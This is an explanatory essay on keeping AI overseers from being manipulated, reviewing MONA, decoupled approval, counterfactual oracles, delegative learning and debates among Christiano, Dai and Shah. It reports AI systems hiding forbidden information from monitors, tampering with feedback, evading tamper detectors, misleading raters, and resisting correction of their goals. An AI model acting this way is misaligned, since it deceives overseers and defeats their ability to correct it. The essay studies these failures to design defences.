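In another setting, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English applicant with the same finances had "very little disposable income". The monitor penalised almost nothing. When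 the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

The monitor may not be the reason the model hid nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They suspect it tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

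The remaining setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, but an agent that considered only the next step did not.

These experiments show that MONA can remove a reward for influencing later steps, but they don't show how it performs with human overseers, because no person rated anything in them. The loan application experiment is closest to the official's case, because the model's first step shaped the information that a later decision depended on.

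The protection disappears if the overseer waits for results before he rates. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the summary based on how well that decision turned out. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because it could steer the fixed copy. Similarly, if the official waits until June to rate the March report, he will use standards that the report has shaped. Better forecasters do not necessarily help. Traders in a prediction market might notice hidden information in a loan summary and forecast a high score, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would unknowingly reward the trick.

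MONA also makes a system somewhat less capable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rated that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. Removing the incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour, because other parts of a model's training may still lead it to try to influence people. The official may also happen to like the narrow report in March, and reading it will then change his values anyway.

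### Rating an action the AI did not take

Sometimes an action affects the overseer before he rates it. Suppose the assistant can send the official either a plain report on fares or an invitation to a lavish bus conference. The conference leaves him in a generous mood, so he rates the invitation highly. MONA would then reinforce sending the invitation, even though MONA ignores everything that happens later.

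Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed having the overseer rate a different action. In each situation s, the system draws two actions independently from its policy π, which gives the probability of each action. It takes action a and asks the overseer to rate action k. It then updates its parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

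where d̃ is the rating the system receives, α controls the size of the update, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. A high rating makes k more likely and leaves the system with no direct evidence about a.

Suppose the official, when uninfluenced, rates the report 0.8 and the invitation 0.5, and the assistant chooses each half the time. Attending the conference adds 0.5 to whatever he rates next. If he rates the action the assistant has just taken, the invitation gets 1.0 and beats the report. With decoupling, half of his ratings of each action come just after the conference, so the report averages 1.05 and the invitation 0.75, which preserves the report's lead of 0.3.

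The argument holds more generally if the received rating is δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the overseer's undistorted rating and c is the distortion caused by the action taken. Because the system draws a and k independently, the average effect of the distortion on the update is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so a uniform bonus cannot make every action more likely. On average, the update is the same as with undistorted ratings.

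This proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount whichever action the overseer rates. Some assumption about the distortion is necessary. Uesato and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form. For example, if every rating came back as 10 whatever the official thought, no algorithm could learn what he preferred.

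Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed amount.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
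| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval of single actions, before any decoupling. An agent trained this way tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. Detecting and punishing tampering worked badly. The detector had caught every case of tampering by another agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

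Each result is an average over two training runs, and the approval came from a neural network rather than a person. The proof's assumption did not hold exactly in this world, so decoupling can work even when the assumption is somewhat violated.

A good mood may raise all of a person's ratings by roughly the same amount, but a change in values will not. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings and fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the official rates conference invitations 0.5 and reports 0.8, and attending a conference adds 1 to his rating of invitations only. If the assistant sends an invitation with probability p, the average rating of invitations is 0.5 + p, which exceeds 0.8 when p is above 0.3. Training then makes invitations more common, which raises their rating further. If p is below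 0.3, training makes invitations rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still works when the system seldom chooses such actions, but they have not proved it.

The narrow passenger report would cause a different problem, because it raises his rating of free buses and lowers his ratings of other policies. Decoupling does not reward the report for this effect, but each time he reads it and then rates free buses, the update makes the assistant more likely to recommend them, so his altered values still shape the AI. Decoupled ratings are also harder to give, since he has to judge advice that the city did not follow and imagine what would have happened.

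### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assumed that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and that it would prefer release to any other reward. They looked for a way to score its answers that would give it no reason to choose such an answer.

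Suppose the official asks how many people will ride the buses next year if the city makes them free. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the official read the answer. Occasionally, a random event erases the answer before anyone can read it. The city makes the buses free anyway, and an automated system counts the passengers and scores the forecast. The oracle's reward is

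R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, o is the forecast, and F is the number of passengers. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A manipulative answer can work only on a reader, and the oracle earns nothing in the cases where it has one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same point in a diagram of two worlds, in which only the world without readers affects the oracle's reward.

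Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on forecasts of company profits that influenced the profits themselves. One company made a profit of 6 if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast, so a published forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make the profit 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to forecast the profits that companies made when nobody saw its answers. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others, since publication changed the profits.

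This kind of error can be useful. If the oracle forecasts overcrowded buses, the official can buy more buses and make the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this case for warnings that prevent what they predict. It also describes a version in which answers are erased only in the world the system uses for planning, so people do not have to discard real ones. The forecast then depends on how accurately that planning world represents what people would do without the forecast.

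In the original design, the city must sometimes carry out the policy without having read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the similar example of a medical treatment, where the oracle's answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The automated scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. And if the official responds to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle's forecast will include the effects of the second one's answer.

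Learning can also be slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased and the oracle needs 1,000 scored forecasts, people will have to ask roughly 100,000 questions.

### Treating corruption as a state to avoid

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, approached the problem by studying how an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which one action earns a reward of 1 for as long as the agent repeats it, while another leaves the agent unable to earn any reward ever again. An agent that does not know which is which cannot safely find out by trying both. Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who already knows enough to avoid such traps.

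The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one according to its probability and works out the best action if that hypothesis is true. It takes that action only if the adviser would have some chance of taking it too under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets him decide, watches what he does and updates its probabilities. It drops hypotheses that become very unlikely. The assistant would therefore introduce the narrow report only if it was confident that the official might choose one himself.

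*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) extended the idea to corrupt states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward is reliable. The analysis replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a dead end that gives zero reward, whatever reward the agent would observe there. If an official obsessed with passenger numbers is corrupted under the assistant's hypotheses, the assistant gives zero value to his rating of 0.95 for free buses.

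The guarantee covers how much the agent loses by not knowing the world in advance:

best achievable value − agent's expected value = O((1 − γ)^(1/4))

Values lie between 0 and 1, and O means "at most a constant multiple of", for γ close to 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future counts and the smaller the loss. Making 1 − γ 10,000 times smaller reduces the limit on the loss tenfold. In the 2019 version, which does not deal with corruption, the same change raises the limit on how often the agent must consult its adviser only tenfold.

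The guarantee requires the adviser to start in an uncorrupted state, and imposes four conditions for as long as he remains in one:

- None of his own actions can lead to a corrupt state.
- He never takes an action that sacrifices long-run value.
- He always has more than some fixed minimum chance of taking a nearly optimal action.
- Some nearly optimal action is certain to keep the state uncorrupted.

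A corrupted adviser may behave in any way. The hypotheses must also agree about the reward wherever they agree that nothing is corrupt. These conditions are weaker than those of Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the adviser knew the reward and he had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

A real official would probably fail the first condition. He reads newspapers that share his politics, listens to persuasive colleagues and might order the narrow report himself. If he did, the assistant would learn that ordering it was safe. Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it assumes an adviser who can already avoid any catastrophe.

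In a later discussion, a reader asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review everything the AI did. Kosoy answered that the existing version was more or less a less demanding form of such a review, though a conservative one. The reader also worried that an adviser might fail to recognise a dangerous device that the AI had built. Kosoy suggested that the adviser could record his reasoning in a diary before carrying out any complicated plan. The AI would then have to justify its plans with explanations that the adviser could have written. She thought this would give some protection against manipulation but not enough, since the AI could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

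She also accepted that real corruption is a matter of degree, but her model treats each state as either corrupt or sound. She hoped to replace this division with a limit on how far the AI's behaviour could differ from the adviser's.

### Proposals that mislead during a single reading

Suppose that in June the assistant can submit either of two fares proposals. The official would rate the honest one 0.8 and the other, which contains a chart with a misleading scale, 0.9. The chart misleads him before he enters the rating, so training on immediate ratings still favours the misleading proposal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a rater believe that an action will turn out well, and that the method cannot stop a chatbot from learning to flatter users in a single reply.

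Decoupling does not help either, because the official has to read a proposal in order to rate it. The distortion now depends on the proposal he is rating, so it is m(k) and not a constant, and it adds

E[m(k) ∇ log π(k | s)]

to the average update. This is generally not zero, and it makes proposals more likely if they mislead him more than others do. Kosoy's method would keep the assistant from using the chart only if the official would never have drawn one like it himself.

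Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but no larger. The official might rate one chart at a time instead of a fifty-page proposal. That gives the assistant less opportunity to mislead him, but he may still misread a single chart.

The official could also look at results before rating. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated outcome of an AI's advice. If the official saw a simulation of next year's buses, he would be less likely to trust the misleading chart. But his rating would then depend on outcomes, which can again reward the AI for shaping them over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues think it will be safer to rate actions in advance and to use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against proposals that mislead in a single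 step.

The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem because nobody reads the answers that earn its reward. A misleading chart would not affect the automated passenger count. But the official no longer has a system that aims at what he would approve of. The oracle can predict how many people would ride free buses, but he has to judge for himself whether that would justify a tax rise.

He could try to recover some of what he has lost by asking the oracle to forecast his own verdict. Whenever the answer was erased, he would study a fares policy for a month without seeing the forecast and then rate it, and the automated system would compare his rating with the forecast. The oracle could not influence his verdict. But if an AI writes the policy to earn a high rating from him, he is again reading a proposal that training has selected for its effect on him.

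## Idealised, isolated and AI-assisted overseers

The official who rates his assistant's advice on bus fares trains the assistant through those ratings, and he is also the person it is supposed to serve. In the systems Christiano had in mind, different people would fill these two roles, and most of the protections that work for one would not work for the other.

### Overseers and users

In Christiano's comparison with Google, the engineer is the overseer and the website visitor is the user. A company can choose its overseers carefully, train them and control what they read at work, but it can't do this with its users.

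A corrupted overseer spoils the AI's training, which affects every customer. If a bad argument corrupts a single customer, the AI may still have learned what its designers intended, but it then competently serves wishes that the customer would once have rejected. According to Christiano, developers could align an AI and still face this second problem. He also thought the overseer's role might be temporary, since developers need people to demonstrate corrigible reasoning only because nobody understands it well enough to write it down.

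Dai asked whether Christiano's earlier argument for corrigibility, which involved only one person, still worked if one person trained the AI and another used it. In that argument, an AI that knows roughly what its overseer wants also knows that the overseer would like it to have a more accurate picture. It therefore helps to correct its own mistakes, and small initial errors should shrink. Christiano answered that the overseer would train a system to answer questions such as what an agent should do to be corrigible to the customer it is working for. The customer gets a corrigible AI only if the overseer wants him to have one.

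Dai pointed out that this kind of corrigibility would be narrow. The AI would refuse to give customers its source code or tell them how to hack into a bank, and Google would be unlikely to let them modify it or switch it off. Dai suggested calling it "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". Christiano had already accepted that the AI would probably be imperfectly corrigible because Google's engineers have imperfect motives. Customers therefore depend on the overseer's judgement as well as their own.

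### Training the supervisors

Shah hoped that developers could train the people who supervise AI systems not to have human safety problems, since this would make the technical problem much easier. He imagined each AI having its own highly trained supervisors. The AI would learn from them how to judge whether people were ready for a new technology and would apply this to cases the supervisors never saw, so they would not have to rule on every request.

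Dai asked whether these supervisors would also have to stop anyone without the same training from running an AI. Shah said they probably would, though he had not thought about it much. Dai then objected that such a powerful position carries a high risk of corruption, and that it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevents it. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it ruled out the idea.

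The effects of power are also harder to test for than gullibility. A trainer can show candidates a thousand misleading arguments and reject anyone who accepts too many, but cannot safely give a candidate temporary control over the world's AI systems, because the candidate might not give it back. Candidates have no such power during training, so their good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how they would act with it. Developers could divide the power among many supervisors and replace them often, but supervisors who had all taken the same course might share any fault it left in them.

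Shah expected good habits of reasoning to protect only partly against deliberate manipulation, and Christiano thought it clear that nobody could remove most of the supervisors' faults.

### An overseer in safer conditions

In December 2018 Dai suggested an AI design that could survive the corruption of the people who trained it. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to the views that a group of idealised overseers would settle on after reflection. An idealised overseer is a hypothetical version of a real person who thinks for longer and in safer conditions. Dai's example was a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular person does. The emulation would live in a familiar, supportive virtual world with others for company, where no outside AI could manipulate it and nothing strange would happen to it without warning.

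Running such a simulation would take too much computing power, so Dai proposed giving the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from real people. Once the AI was powerful enough, it could work out the idealised people's views directly. If the real people had become corrupt in the meantime, it could stop relying on them.

In this design, a rating has a different function. An approval-directed AI treats the official's rating as its target, but Dai's AI would treat the rating as evidence about a target that stays the same when the official changes. Suppose the AI starts with even odds on whether an idealised official would favour free buses. The real official, while his judgement is sound, agrees with his idealised self 90% of the time. Once he is obsessed with passenger numbers, he favours free buses whatever his idealised self would say. If c is the probability that he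 is already obsessed, and he now says he favours free buses, Bayes' rule gives

P(idealised official favours them) = (0.9 + 0.1c) / (1 + c)

If the AI is certain that the official is sound, his answer makes it 90% confident. If it thinks there is an even chance that he is obsessed, its confidence is only 63%, and if it is certain that he is obsessed, his answer gives it no information. The protection depends on the AI estimating c well, which requires knowing a good deal about how people become corrupt. An AI that underestimates the chance of corruption will keep trusting a corrupted official.

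In a summary of the proposal, Shah first suggested that the AI could begin to disregard real people when they started contradicting one another a lot in unfamiliar situations. Dai thought this was too late, because everyone might be corrupted in the same way and so still agree. He wanted the AI to start estimating the idealised people's views as soon as it could, to protect itself from real people, and to resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal.

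That resistance is risky because the designers might describe the idealised people badly. Real people might notice the mistake, but the AI would treat their attempts to fix it as possible signs of corruption. Christiano suggested that safety and corrigibility need not conflict, because an AI can be corrigible to anyone, including an idealised human. Dai replied that even idealised humans are not perfectly safe, so some conflict would remain. An idealised overseer also can't correct a fault in the AI unless the AI can already work out fairly accurately what the overseer would say about it.

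### What a sheltered person might miss

Shah initially said that in many situations he would trust the people who were there more than idealised people reasoning from somewhere safe. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, then accepted an offer to be waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that descriptions had not. Shah also argued that the real world would be unfamiliar to people living in a sheltered one, so they might misjudge it, just as real people misjudge strange situations.

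Christiano answered that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai added that they could do so once they had worked out how to do it safely, whereas real people have to deal with strange new situations whether they are ready or not. Shah had thought idealisation was meant to avoid experiences that might corrupt someone. After their replies, he withdrew his claim about trusting real people more.

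The reply works best for people who know what they are missing. Someone confident that waterboarding is acceptable may see no reason to try it, even though the experience might show him he is wrong. He may also refuse because it would hurt. Shah raised this as a possible problem, since a person in a comfortable simulation has a reason to avoid a painful experience even if he needs it to decide well for people outside.

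Dai had raised a related concern that if the values a person would reach on reflection include some selfishness, the idealised person may favour himself over the real person he represents. For example, an idealised official might ask the AI to keep his own pleasant world running for as long as possible and care little about the city's buses. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that an idealised person might also conclude, correctly in Dai's example, that he was probably in a simulation, and behave differently as a result. Christiano accepted that idealisation might unavoidably distort a person in both ways.

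Another participant thought the word "idealised" was misleading. The modelled people might be inaccurate predictions of real humans, or might stay sane for only an hour of continuous operation. Outside their safe surroundings, they would have the same weaknesses as anyone else and might make worse decisions. Their advantage is that designers can use them where no real person could serve, such as in a definition of an AI's goal. If the first models were good enough, they might help build more accurate ones. But the first models would then be judging their successors, and a shared fault could pass from one version to the next.

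### Filtering what reaches a person

An idealised overseer does not help a user who is reading his messages today. The user could have his own AI screen them, but as Dai described in 2018, it would be at a disadvantage because an attacker can measure its own success, while a defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Nobody knows how to define that difference.

Training a filter on examples does not avoid this problem, because someone has to label the examples. If a manipulative message persuades the labeller, they will probably label it as useful information, so the labels are least reliable for the most effective attacks.

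Even a good filter would miss some manipulation and block some useful messages. Suppose a user receives 1,000 messages that could change his values, and 100 of them are manipulative. If his AI catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, five manipulative messages get through and he loses 45 useful ones. The five would be a small problem if attackers didn't know about the filter, but an attacker with a copy of it could test messages in advance and send only those that pass.

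The user could refuse all outside contact, but he would lose conversations that might improve his views. Dai noted that the user would have to refuse contact with other people as well as AIs, because he could not tell which people were repeating what somebody else's AI had told them to say.

Filtering also gives the user's own AI great influence over what the user believes. Dai asked Christiano how anyone could call an AI benign if it led its user to false philosophical conclusions, or let another AI's messages do so. Christiano used "benign" more narrowly, to mean that the AI is not trying to bring about something bad. He said a window is benign in this sense, but it won't protect anyone from seeing something that drives them crazy. He hoped that a benign and powerful AI would be enough to keep its user safe.

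### People in a box

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, compared Christiano's views with those of senior researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the theory of safe AI. She said Christiano was optimistic partly because an AI might pursue people's limited, near-term aims without a theory of what they ultimately want. It would then only need to preserve the conditions for people to reflect on that later.

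Dai replied that one disagreement was about how much outside support people need before they can be expected to work out their real values. He called this "metaphilosophical paternalism". By his account, MIRI thought people needed a lot of support and that providing it was hard but probably achievable, while Christiano had come to expect people to manage with less. In 2012 Christiano had imagined a person reflecting in a fairly safe simulated environment, but in his later proposals people had to deal with possibly hostile messages from superintelligent AIs while short of time. Dai was more pessimistic than either. In philosophy, people usually can't check ideas by experiment or mathematical proof, and he thought their reasoning then tends to diverge, as it does in politics and religion.

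Taylor suggested a test case in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a box for 100 years while it gathers resources, then lets them decide what to do with those resources. They could leave some questions for another century. Dai thought the 10,000 cleverest, sanest and most philosophically able people alive might give a reasonable answer within the first 100 years. Christiano thought even one person with a day to think would be good enough, though a larger group with more time would be better.

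Christiano and Dai disagreed because they expected different things of the group. Christiano wanted people who could make some progress, such as learning to think better or to become more intelligent without losing their values, and then do the same again. Dai wanted people who could eventually solve every important philosophical problem, including ones harder than any they had met, and who could refrain from using enormous power until they knew how to use it safely. He asked how many would vote to return to the box if 100 years turned out to be too short. Christiano thought many would be content if life inside kept improving and the box grew into something like a city and then a country.

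They also disagreed about security. Christiano argued that protecting the box should be no harder than protecting the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could avoid passing any messages to the people inside. Dai replied that an AI can copy itself and compare the copies, move to safer hardware or redesign its own software, while a box of living people can do none of these things. He added that an attacker might find a way to send the people a message that did not count as a breach under the AI's definition of security. Christiano answered that once people could live as emulations, the AI could protect them in the same ways it protects itself.

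Another participant raised a problem that good security would not solve. After 100 years, the people might discover decision-making principles that the AI's designers had never considered. If the AI could not understand those principles, the group could not give it the right instructions.

### Separating reflection from competition

Christiano later looked for a way to protect reflection without isolating anyone. He distinguished deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. Deliberation lets people adopt views they really believe and trust an AI only when its judgement seems better than their own, while competition pushes them to adopt whatever views spread best and hand decisions to whatever AI is available first.

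If two people, Alice and Bob, agreed to stop competing until they knew what they wanted, they would have to halt any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano proposed that they instead separate competing from working out what they want. Each would have an aligned AI that earned money, fought if necessary and kept its owner safe. Alice and Bob could take their time deciding what they wanted, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gained. If the AIs shielded them well enough, their conclusions would not depend much on who was winning.

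Christiano could not fit persuasion neatly into this plan. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other does not, but each also has reason to leave out inconvenient facts or exploit the other's fears. Each may also want to become smarter sooner than is wise, to out-argue the other. They could agree early on to avoid manipulation, but they would need a definition of it, and Dai thought almost nobody was working on one. They could also think separately for a very long time, but then they would not learn from each other, and by the time they met again, either might have become hostile and learned to hide it. Christiano suggested that they could share records of what had happened to each of them in the meantime. He expected the result to be messy, and he credited much of this analysis to Dai.

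Before either knows who will end up with the power, Alice and Bob might also want to promise to treat each other well. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, Alice or Bob may win before they reach an agreement, and the winner then has less reason to make the promise. Christiano thought they could quickly make a smaller agreement, such as agreeing to stay ignorant of the result until they had finished talking.

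Living people also think slowly. Christiano had imagined this period of reflection lasting at least ten years and perhaps a generation, but later said this might not be realistic.

### How much bad deliberation might cost

Removing competition could also remove a check on bad thinking. Christiano gave the example of a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to false beliefs and absurd conclusions about what to do. Normally, people with more accurate views would outcompete it. If an AI protected the community's share of resources however badly the community reasoned, its members could spend that share on projects nobody really liked until they began to reason sensibly.

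Dai suspected that competition had done much more than this. He thought present-day standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and had spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, since people partly choose their beliefs to show which group they belong to. Christiano saw little evidence that societies would slide back permanently. Dai agreed that such evidence was hard to get, but thought standards were slipping badly at the time. He gave examples from both sides of American politics, including someone he had once trusted with much of his money, who now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to have a COVID vaccine. Such cases show that capable people can firmly hold false beliefs, but they don't show that those beliefs are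 permanent.

Dai then asked what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. He included people who never abandon a bad idea and people who accept one and then ask their AIs to make it permanent. He put the loss at "easily >50%". Christiano guessed a 10% loss from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from harder failures. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce most of the second.

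These figures are expected losses of value, not probabilities of a particular disaster. A 20% loss could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything, or a certainty that the future will be one fifth worse than it could have been. The figures also cover every kind of bad deliberation, by individuals and by whole societies, so deliberate manipulation by AI accounts for only part of them. Neither man offered a model or data, and Christiano said the boundaries of his categories were unclear.

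Christiano thought most of the first 10% came from people gaining the ability to make a bad view permanent. He was therefore most inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible, even if people wanted to make them. He thought the value lost to bad deliberation was about as important a problem as AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. Even so, he was considerably more optimistic than Dai.

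### Teaching an AI to do philosophy

Another of Dai's ideas relies much less on people being sound. Researchers would study metaphilosophy (what philosophy is and how people make progress in it), then program or teach an AI to reason well about philosophical questions. The AI could then work out for itself what is good, without treating any person's verdict as final. Dai thought in 2018 that this might be the only way to solve human safety problems completely.

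Shah doubted that an AI could completely succeed at this, because people had spent thousands of years trying to work out what is good without reaching much consensus. Dai replied that all this thinking was a tiny fraction of the computation that the universe could support. He also said that few people had tried to work out what philosophical reasoning is, so the problem might be manageable. He had been more pessimistic in an earlier comment on Taylor's post, where he wrote that even after someone found a promising approach, it would probably take decades to understand metaphilosophy well enough to build on it.

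Designers who postpone philosophical questions still make philosophical assumptions. Dai argued in November 2025 that if there are objective moral truths, an AI should find and follow them, and aligning it to human values would be pointless. If there are none, an AI built to follow them would be disastrous. On another theory, moral statements do not express beliefs, and Dai takes this to imply that people cannot be wrong about their values. An AI built on that theory would not help people avoid moral mistakes, which would be disastrous if they can make them. Dai thought many alignment researchers implicitly make this last assumption by ignoring the question of how people should think about their values.

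In 2018, Dai feared that someone would build an unsafe AI before researchers had time to develop such ideas properly. In 2025, he warned in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against persuasion by AI might require a solution to metaphilosophy. Judging by comparable fields, he thought this could take at least several decades, and he argued for a long pause in AI development. One reader replied that no achievable pause would last long enough to help. Elsewhere on the page, another commenter argued that theoretical computer science, and the theory of AI in particular, had finally made such philosophical problems tractable.

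In more recent comments, Dai argues that AI might make matters worse because it may become better at convincing people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. Developers train AI systems with huge amounts of data or with quick, easily obtained feedback. Little of either is available for philosophy, but feedback on persuasion is plentiful because a system can see whether someone agreed. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans, support Dai's view of persuasion. His view of philosophy rests on an argument about training. But he has also noted that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers mostly don't have to wait for experimental results.

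A helpful AI could expand the arguments on a moral question by adding objections, replies and further replies. Dai points out that this tree of arguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people must explore before they can trust a conclusion. Philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree. AI may make that literature too large for anyone to read in time, and many people will be tempted to let the AI decide. Dai therefore thinks the transition to advanced AI will be enormously risky without either solving metaphilosophy or building AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. He thinks this is true even if the AIs helping people are corrigible.

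He also doubts that most people could reflect well even with the time and safety to do it, because they lack both the mental capacity and a good philosophical tradition to work from. Christiano's plan for Alice and Bob depends on their using that time well.

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists corrigibility and amplification combined with distillation among the alignment ideas that Dai thinks have problems. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that making obscure safety problems understandable to company leaders, officials and the public is the most important work. Dai ranks it above looking for solutions directly, because a solution is unlikely to reach deployed AI systems while the people in charge don't understand the problem.
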